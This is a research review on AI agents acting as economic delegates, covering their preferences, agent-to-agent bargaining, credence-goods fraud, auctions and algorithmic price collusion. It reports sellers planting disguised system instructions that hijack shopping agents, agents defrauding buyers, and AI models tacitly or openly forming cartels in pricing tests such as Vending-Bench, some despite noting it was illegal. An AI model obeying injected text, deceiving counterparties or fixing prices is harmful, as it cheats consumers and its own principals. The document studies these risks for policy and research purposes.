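A delegate's errors are easier to predict and correct if it chooses consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different returns and risks. The models preferred portfolios that were clearly better, such as those with a higher return and less risk. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that would let a trader repeatedly take money from the models' principals.

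But the models also responded to things that should not matter. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly they preferred one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no such effect, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Most models also favoured a particular position on the list when the two portfolios were identical. That bias is harmless there, but it could decide the choice between two nearly equal products.

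All twelve models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 25%. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would usually choose the 12% portfolio, and Mistral's Ministral 3 would usually choose the 8% one. A saver who did not specify a risk level would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model they used.

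Other studies disagree about how coherent models are. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving things such as shutdown, deletion and leisure time. It found meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off, and no detectable trade-off in 26. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The results may differ because models have far more training in answering questions than in weighing their own deletion.

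Greater coherence does not necessarily make a model a better delegate. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A shopping agent with these preferences might stop comparing offers too early, or not mention that the buyer's favourite brand is poor value. The models also ranked question types similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. If their preferences about products also converged as models improved, their errors would become less random and less likely to cancel out. Huang and Diggans's results suggest that this has not happened yet.

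Principals can only partly steer models by stating their preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They used each model's choices and its estimates of the probability of illness to infer how it weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The inferred weights explained 61% to 82% of a model's decisions, while the weights the models reported when asked explained only 24% to 60%. Asking an agent about its goals is therefore a poor way to check how it makes decisions.

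When Yamin and colleagues told the models which weights to use, most moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning effort and in 25% at minimal effort. Allouah and colleagues similarly found that telling a shopping agent to be sensitive to price worked, but telling it to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference.

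Further training seems to work better than instructions. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one of them almost zero, and its choices closely matched each level. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow instructions more reliably. But even a perfectly steerable agent needs a principal who can describe what they want. A pension fund can state its risk tolerance as a number and pay to train a model on it, while most households will probably rely on whatever preferences the developer's training produced.

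## Shopping and bargaining between agents of unequal ability

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants can still get a bad price if the other side's agent bargains better. The trade usually still goes through, so the harm is unequal treatment rather than lost efficiency.

### Anthropic's office market

The best evidence from trade in real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

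Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that employees swapped the goods after their agents had agreed on the deals. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey.

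Because models were assigned at random, Anthropic could estimate how much the better one was worth. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
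| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.2 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so each price effect is about a fifth of what a typical item cost. A few expensive items raise the mean to $20.05, and the effects are 12 to 13% of that. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus also picked better opportunities, because only completed deals have a price.

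People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so this comparison is weak evidence. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, although an average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. In an ordinary market, people would see only one set of results, so they would find it even harder to notice that their agent was weaker.

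Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that increase came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Anthropic calls this a pilot. The participants volunteered, worked for an AI company, and traded cheap goods with colleagues using their employer's money, so they had little reason to exploit each other's agents. Both models came from one developer. The short interviews also left a lot out; for example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price gap is less likely to be specific to this office. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study of consumer markets with AI agents on both sides, which also found that models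 differ widely in negotiating skill.

### Many sellers and the first offer

A shopper can often avoid a hard bargainer by going to another seller, and an agent could in principle ask every seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this in an artificial market built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant that serves the one to three dishes its customer wants and has amenities such as parking. It searches a directory, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. A meal that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other meal is worth nothing. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and a second set of experiments replaces the restaurants with building contractors.

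When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, which is to find the cheapest restaurant that meets every requirement. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the amenities.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results.

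Bansal and colleagues suspect that the decline is partly due to models accepting early offers. The models chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This preference for early offers usually gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors.

If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking well. Price competition would also weaken. Suppose a meal costs $8 to make and is worth $20 to the customer. If agents compare offers, restaurants undercut one another until the price is close to $8, but if agents take the first acceptable offer, the fastest restaurant can charge almost $20. The experiment did not test this, because the menu prices came with the synthetic data.

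Weaker models were also easier to cheat. Some businesses put fake awards in their descriptions, or text disguised as system instructions telling agents to choose them. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, businesses that used disguised instructions often received every payment. People with cheap agents could therefore lose money to fraud as well as to better bargainers.

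Nobody appears to have published a retest on the leading models of late 2026, and Microsoft's project page still gave the original results in June 2026. Newer models probably handle long lists better, especially when they have time to reason. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), which measures a marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, still found a strong bias in AI shopping agents toward whatever comes first.

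### Skill at instructing an agent

People using the same model would still get different results. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had people write instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller's agent could always trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer's could always get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Everyone had the same goal, because each participant's bonus rose with the money their agents won.

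The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. The content of the instructions explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

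This looks like the opposite of Project Deal, where the model mattered and the instructions did not. Anthropic acknowledges the tension. The most likely explanation is that participants' skill at writing instructions had little effect in Project Deal, because Claude interviewed everyone and Anthropic wrote the instructions from the answers. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a whole strategy themselves. Asking for an aggressive tone is also a much smaller change than writing a better plan. If this is right, a good interview could remove much of the disadvantage of people who write poor instructions, and a developer could provide one cheaply.

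*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a larger tournament, which confirms that instructions matter. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another, producing over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. Some classic principles of human negotiation still worked, as did new tactics that only make sense between machines.

### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

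An agent can have an advantage over an equally able one if it knows more. A mechanic knows what repairs a car needs, but the owner often can't tell, even after the work is done. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for these goods in March 2026 with GPT-5.1 in every role.

Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers know which it is. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6. Sellers can cheat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem, or by charging the price of the expensive treatment for the cheap one.

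In markets that lasted one round, sellers with no special instructions asked an average of 8 for the expensive treatment. A buyer who paid that and got the cheap treatment would lose 3 on average, because the cheap treatment had an even chance of bringing in 10. The buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. When the rules made sellers liable for solving the problem, every buyer took part.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market. The sellers' agents again had no special instructions. The table compares these markets with an earlier laboratory experiment in which people played the same roles. Each cell gives the figure for people first, then the figure for agents.

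| Market | Average price | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Buyer's earnings per round | Seller's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, anonymous sellers | 5.4 → 4.7 | 73% → 100% | 1.2 → 1.6 | 2.4 → 2.0 |
| No rules, identifiable sellers | 5.8 → 4.6 | 64% → 87% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 2.2 |
| Buyers see which treatment they got, anonymous sellers | 5.2 → 2.7 | 53% → 100% | 2.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 0.7 |
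| Buyers see which treatment they got, identifiable sellers | 5.6 → 2.9 | 36% → 99% | 2.6 → 2.9 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

Trade was also much more concentrated than in the human experiment, because the agents tended to buy from the seller with the lowest price. A seller with any customers in a round served about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment.

Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions, which gave 16 combinations of rules and objectives. Buyers earned more than sellers in all but two. When the instructions told sellers to care about fairness or about the buyer's payoff as well as their own, fraud almost disappeared and buyers always did much better than human buyers had. When sellers had no objective or maximised their own profit, buyers did better than human buyers in four cases and worse in the other four. This mixed result is more realistic, because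 most businesses would not tell their agents to put fairness first.

Rules that protect people can also fail to protect agents. When sellers were anonymous, letting human buyers see which treatment they got raised the market's efficiency from 13% to 34%. With default agents, the same rule lowered efficiency from 47% to 9%. A careful buyer would look at the seller's mark-ups, because a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. The buyers' agents mostly looked for low prices, so equal mark-ups won a seller no extra customers. The agent results come from one model, with 15 simulated markets for each combination, and a model that reasoned better about incentives might behave differently.

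### Whether cheap agents widen or narrow the gap

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways people could be unequally served: some have no agent, some have a worse one, and some can run only a few while others run thousands. They argue that this divide differs from earlier ones because agents act on their own and compete directly. A person with a weak bargaining agent loses money to someone with a strong one, which doesn't happen just because one person has a slower laptop than another.

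The gap in agents' ability could also follow existing wealth. Suppose a premium agent costs $200 a month and gets prices 5% better than a free one. The savings exceed the fee only for someone who uses it to negotiate more than $4,000 of purchases a month. Richer households and firms would buy it, and their savings would widen the wealth gap.

AI agents could instead make bargaining more equal. Wealthy people already hire lawyers and brokers, while others negotiate alone or don't try, so a competent agent that costs a few dollars would most help people who have no one to bargain for them. Sharp and colleagues take this possibility seriously. The cost of running models is falling, and for many tasks a better model may add little once an agent is good enough. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper.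 They also expect congestion and deliberately confusing prices, and consider the net effect an open question.

The equalising argument is convincing for search but much less so for haggling. The cheapest flight is the same whoever finds it, so a premium agent adds nothing once a free one can find it. In a negotiation over a fixed sum, the outcome depends on the agents' relative ability, so a buyer gains nothing if both agents improve equally.

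Differences in agents' bargaining ability matter more when more prices are negotiated. Most shops post one price for everybody, partly because bargaining over a toaster would cost more in staff time than it could earn, and this protects people who bargain badly. Agents make bargaining almost free, so sellers could start negotiating individual prices for ordinary goods. Differences between agents would then affect far more of a household's spending.

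### Auctions

One remedy is to choose trading rules that leave less room for skill. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. A simple agent can do that as well as a clever one. Opening all the bids together at a deadline also removes the advantage of answering first.

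Many real auctions are first-price, where winners pay their own bids. These are easier to run than second-price auctions, and bidders don't have to trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid honestly. But each bidder gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the item can go to a bidder who values it less. If one agent values it at $10 and bids $7, while another values it at $8 and bids $7.50, the second agent wins and $2 of value is lost.

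Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied how large this loss is when AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. In general, a first-price auction achieves at least 63% of the possible value (1 − 1/e), or 86.5% if bidders' values are independent. They prove that close rivals raise the guarantee. If a second bidder always values the prompt at half the average top value or more, competition keeps the winning bid at or above that level, which secures the first 50% of the possible value. The auction also achieves at least 63% of the rest, for a total of about 82%.

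In their simulations, published in October 2026, the auction did far better than these bounds. With 110 models bidding on more than 30,000 prompts, it achieved 99.2% of the possible value, and 98.8% under the worst plausible pattern of bidding they could find. Always using the single best model would have achieved 78.1%, and using the best model for each type of prompt would have achieved 89.4%.

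Close competition matters more than the number of bidders. In that worst case, the loss was 0.4% of the value with four similar models and 5.1% with one strong model and three weak rivals. Replacing one weak rival with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%. A platform can therefore protect an auction by screening out weak bidders or by entering its own model, whose bid acts as a minimum price.

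These percentages measure whether the right agent wins, not how the gains are divided. The lone strong model bid 29% below its value, compared with 12% for the winner among similar models, so it kept much more of the gain. The simulation also assumes that users honestly report how good an answer was and bidders do not coordinate, which the next section discusses.

### Mediators

Agents' owners can also harm one another through the agents they choose. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, two firms negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. The first firm does best with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model plus the tool, whatever the other chooses. Each then earns 3.90, but if both had used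 strong models without the tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23 respectively.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, to change these choices. If the mediator bans the tool, both firms use cheap models and their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm's payoff falls slightly, to 3.85.

They also applied the idea to data on bargaining between 13 real models. Restricting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11.3%. Recommending pairs of models and offering vouchers for following the advice raised it by 29.6%, with an expected voucher cost of about 10% of the original payoff. The first result depends heavily on the selection, because if the platform had left one outdated Gemini model on the list, both sides might have chosen it and done worse than with no restriction. *Formal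 Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) also found that mediation performed best among several mechanisms in a simulated marketplace, but it ran each mechanism only once, with one model.

A mediator must know a great deal about the agents and want the right outcome. A platform that sells models could easily favor its own when recommending them. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can do more harm than good, and want research into when markets need it.

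### Equal access and duties of loyalty

Sharp and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a basic level of help from AI agents. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. For bargaining, the basic level would have to rise as sellers' agents improve, since an agent that was adequate last year may now lose to them. Subsidies for search and for help with official forms would stay useful for longer.

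Access to a good agent is of limited use if the agent works partly for someone else. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. Sharp and colleagues suggest studying a legal duty that would require public agents to act only in the user's interest, much as a trustee must act for a beneficiary.

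A duty of loyalty would address only the part of the delegation gap that comes from conflicts of interest. Disloyalty did not cause Haiku's worse prices, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. Imposing the duty on sellers' agents could make things worse, since the fraudulent sellers in Erlei and Meub's markets were serving their principals' interests. It would have to be combined with a duty not to deceive the other side, or with liability for the result, the rule that brought every buyer into the one-round markets.

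Enforcement could not depend on complaints, because users may not know they got a bad deal. A regulator could instead run the same purchases through different agents and compare the prices, as Anthropic did. The method in *A Cue's Hidden Price* could also help by measuring, in dollars, how much a sponsored label or a place at the top of the list sways an agent.

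## Pricing agents and collusion

A shopping agent can find the lowest price, but it can do little if every seller's price is high. Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the level that competing sellers would reach if each considered only its immediate profit. In two of the experiments below, AI agents setting prices for rival sellers ended up charging about 22% more than that level. If every price in an economy rose by 22% while money wages stayed the same, real wages would fall by 18%, and firms' owners would gain at workers' expense.

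### How prices stay high without an agreement

Two petrol stations facing each other across a road can collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without ever speaking. Either could win the other's customers by cutting its price, but the rival would see the new price and match it within the hour. If both owners expect this, neither cuts, and both earn more than they would under competition.

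Whether it lasts depends on how much the sellers value future profit. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Suppose each seller earns $100 per period while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts earns $150 for one period, after which the rival retaliates and both earn the competitive profit of $60 forever. Keeping the price high is worth 100/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 150 + 60δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high pays at least as well if:

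δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit) = (150 − 100) / (150 − 60) ≈ 0.56

A dollar next period must therefore be worth at least 56 cents now. Most firms are far more patient than that. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar next period is worth 91 cents now if prices last a year and 99.97 cents if they change daily.

Undercutting is more tempting when the rival may not notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the chance of detection to the condition. In the example above, the required δ rises to 0.71 if the rival detects half of all price cuts, and to 0.93 if it detects a tenth. More sellers also make collusion harder, because an undercutter can take customers from all the others. If products are identical and competition leaves no profit, the required δ is 0.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with five.

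Pricing software makes tacit collusion easier, since it can check rivals' prices constantly and respond at once. Shopping agents make collusion harder, because a small price cut wins more customers if buyers' agents compare every offer. If this raises the profit from deviating from $150 to $200, the discount factor δ needed to sustain collusion rises to 0.71.

The condition shows only that high prices can last, and competitive prices can last just as well among equally patient sellers. The theory does not predict which outcome a particular pair of sellers will reach (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*), so researchers need experiments to find out.

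### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2020. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that tries out prices, tracks how profitable each one is in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. Nobody programmed the sellers to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate, but they still learned to charge high prices and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to the high price. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the study in another programming language and confirmed that the sellers gained 70 to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit.

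These learners are too slow for most real markets. Keppo and colleagues treat such a seller as trained only when its preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which would take more than eleven years at one price an hour.

### Language models as price setters

A language model can set sensible prices without such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into almost the same market. Two firms sold similar products that cost $1 to make. In each of 300 periods, each firm's agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not communicate with each other. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist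 that owned both firms would have charged $1.92.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, one reminding the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability and the other hinting that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting hint, prices averaged $1.69, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profitability reminder, they were much higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents without the hint also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the hint added no new information.

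Newer models behave similarly, though not all to the same degree. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 with the profitability reminder charged an average of $1.79, or 22% above the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the reminder, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the hint, the average price was below the competitive price.

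Bidders can also collude by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both, where competition should push bids up to the full value. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Low bids cost the seller money even if the item still goes to the bidder who values it most.

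Agents set high prices partly because they write notes about avoiding price wars and then act on them. Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the price by about 4 cents on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 92 cents. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars.

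The retaliation was mild. With the profitability reminder, an agent lowered its price by about 10 cents for every dollar its rival had cut in the previous period. Allowing for the agents' tendency to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 10 cents by one firm would eventually lead the other to cut by about 2 cents. Under the experiment's demand formula, a firm that made such a cut from the monopoly price would earn about 10% more. The threat of punishment was therefore too weak to explain the high prices, unless larger cuts would have provoked a much stronger response. The agents seem to have passed up this extra profit out of caution.

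Competitors can easily exploit such caution. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent with the reminder and an agent with the hint, the one with the hint charged less and earned more, though both prices stayed above the competitive level.

### Which differences between sellers matter

Real competitors rarely run identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between agents bring prices down, using a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market. They instructed "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "impatient" agents to use 0, so that only current profit counted. Each row of the table covers ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

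| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price for two sellers | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning seller that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 8% |
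| Two patient, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. But the demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five, and the last column corrects for this. After the correction, five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. This figure is an underestimate, because their prices never settled and the table uses the lowest price in the final period. Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge, though agents might also easily converge on $2.00 because it is a round number.

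The discount factor had a large effect here, but vaguer wording about the timing of profit may not. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between AI agents is fragile, but their test of a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gives weaker support for this. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, which is 57% above the competitive price and also above the monopoly price of $1.92. The average fell to $2.00 when the agents had unequal patience and to $2.09 when they had unequal data, but both prices were still above the monopoly price. Each average comes from only five runs.

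An explicit instruction not to collude lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents to $1.04, barely above the $1 cost. At that price each firm earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would choose to include the instruction. A regulator would also struggle to check whether they had. The instruction may work less well on other models. In Garra's experiment, a similar warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 reduced supracompetitive pricing but did not eliminate it.

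### What the agent sees

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Some agents set a new price every period after reading the full record of past prices, including the rival's. They kept prices high, and consumers got 15% of the gains from trade. Others chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 periods after reading a summary of their own results that left out the rival's prices. Their prices fell towards cost, and consumers got 95% of the gains.

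Bichler and colleagues changed the features one at a time to find out which mattered, using the milder market that Fish and colleagues had used. Letting the agent choose a mix of prices made no difference. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price. With all the changes together, including less frequent updates, the price was 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version was run only five times, and results varied widely between runs.

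Hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices competitive. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that it could still sell at a high price, because the rival was also pricing high. Prices stayed well above the competitive level. Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices either. Four identical agents held the maximum price from period 74 onwards, while mixed groups of three ended near the competitive price. Each of these results comes from a single run.

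Sellers have a reason to adopt AI agents even without collusion. Over 2,000 periods, agents working from summaries took 71 to 72% of the profit in markets they shared with older learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. The agents that kept prices high were more vulnerable. One of them faced an algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about half the maximum.

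However, an agent that undercuts its rival does not necessarily restore competition. In another run, one agent stayed at the maximum price while the other matched or slightly undercut it. The second agent took 66% of the profit, and customers still paid 99% of the maximum price.

### Agents that can send messages

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. When agents can write to one another, some form cartels outright. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has AI models run simulated vending machines, and in its Arena mode several compete at one location. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors proposing prices of $2.50 and $3.00, according to Inc. When the price of water rose to $3, the model noted that its coordination had worked, Futurism reports.

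Later models vary in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors, apparently because it expected the simulation to punish collusion. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

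These cartels often broke down. Reece (2026) recounts a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take their customers. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination. Agents may take more risks in a simulation than in a real business, but the tests show that current models can propose a cartel without being asked.

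### From laboratory duopolies to real markets

Most of the experimental markets are unusually favourable to collusion because they have few sellers, fixed costs and no new entrants, and most agents see every price at once. When Garra added a randomised third seller, prices fell below the competitive level for that market. Other complications matter less, as Fish and colleagues still found prices above the competitive level when demand fluctuated and when one firm had a better product.

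The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Keppo and colleagues cite this finding as a sign that collusion may need similar algorithms. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, though they should have if the software raised margins simply by estimating demand better. The study covers an earlier generation of software and cannot show what strategy the algorithms used.

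Evidence from other industries is less specific. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better demand estimates or a tendency for firms with growing market power to buy such software. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, so direct evidence on language models may come from air fares.

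Petrol stations closely resemble the laboratory markets because they have a few local rivals, similar products and publicly displayed prices. Many online markets for standard goods share these features, and the experiments probably apply best to markets of this kind. They are less informative about markets with dozens of sellers or private prices. If sellers' agents start to negotiate individual prices, as the previous section suggested they might, rivals will find it harder to detect a price cut. That would weaken tacit collusion, but it would also expose buyers with weak agents to worse terms.

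### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices". A firm that keeps its price high because it expects its rival to match any cut does not, by itself, break either rule. One practical reason is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices, whereas it can order competitors to stop exchanging messages.

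Pricing agents make this gap more important because they can reach high prices without leaving the calls and emails that prosecutors usually look for. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, a search of each firm's records would have found an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. The economist Timo Klein, whom they quote, warns that businesses "may not even be aware of what strategy the algorithm has learned". Asking the model would not have helped a merchant either, because when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not lead a seller to collude.

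Recent cases and laws mostly concern shared software and data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old. In October 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices.

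In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade in violation of federal antitrust law merely by licensing the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data.

None of these rules clearly covers two firms that each run their own agent on public prices. California broadly defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. That definition might cover two sellers who give their rivals' prices to the same language model, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

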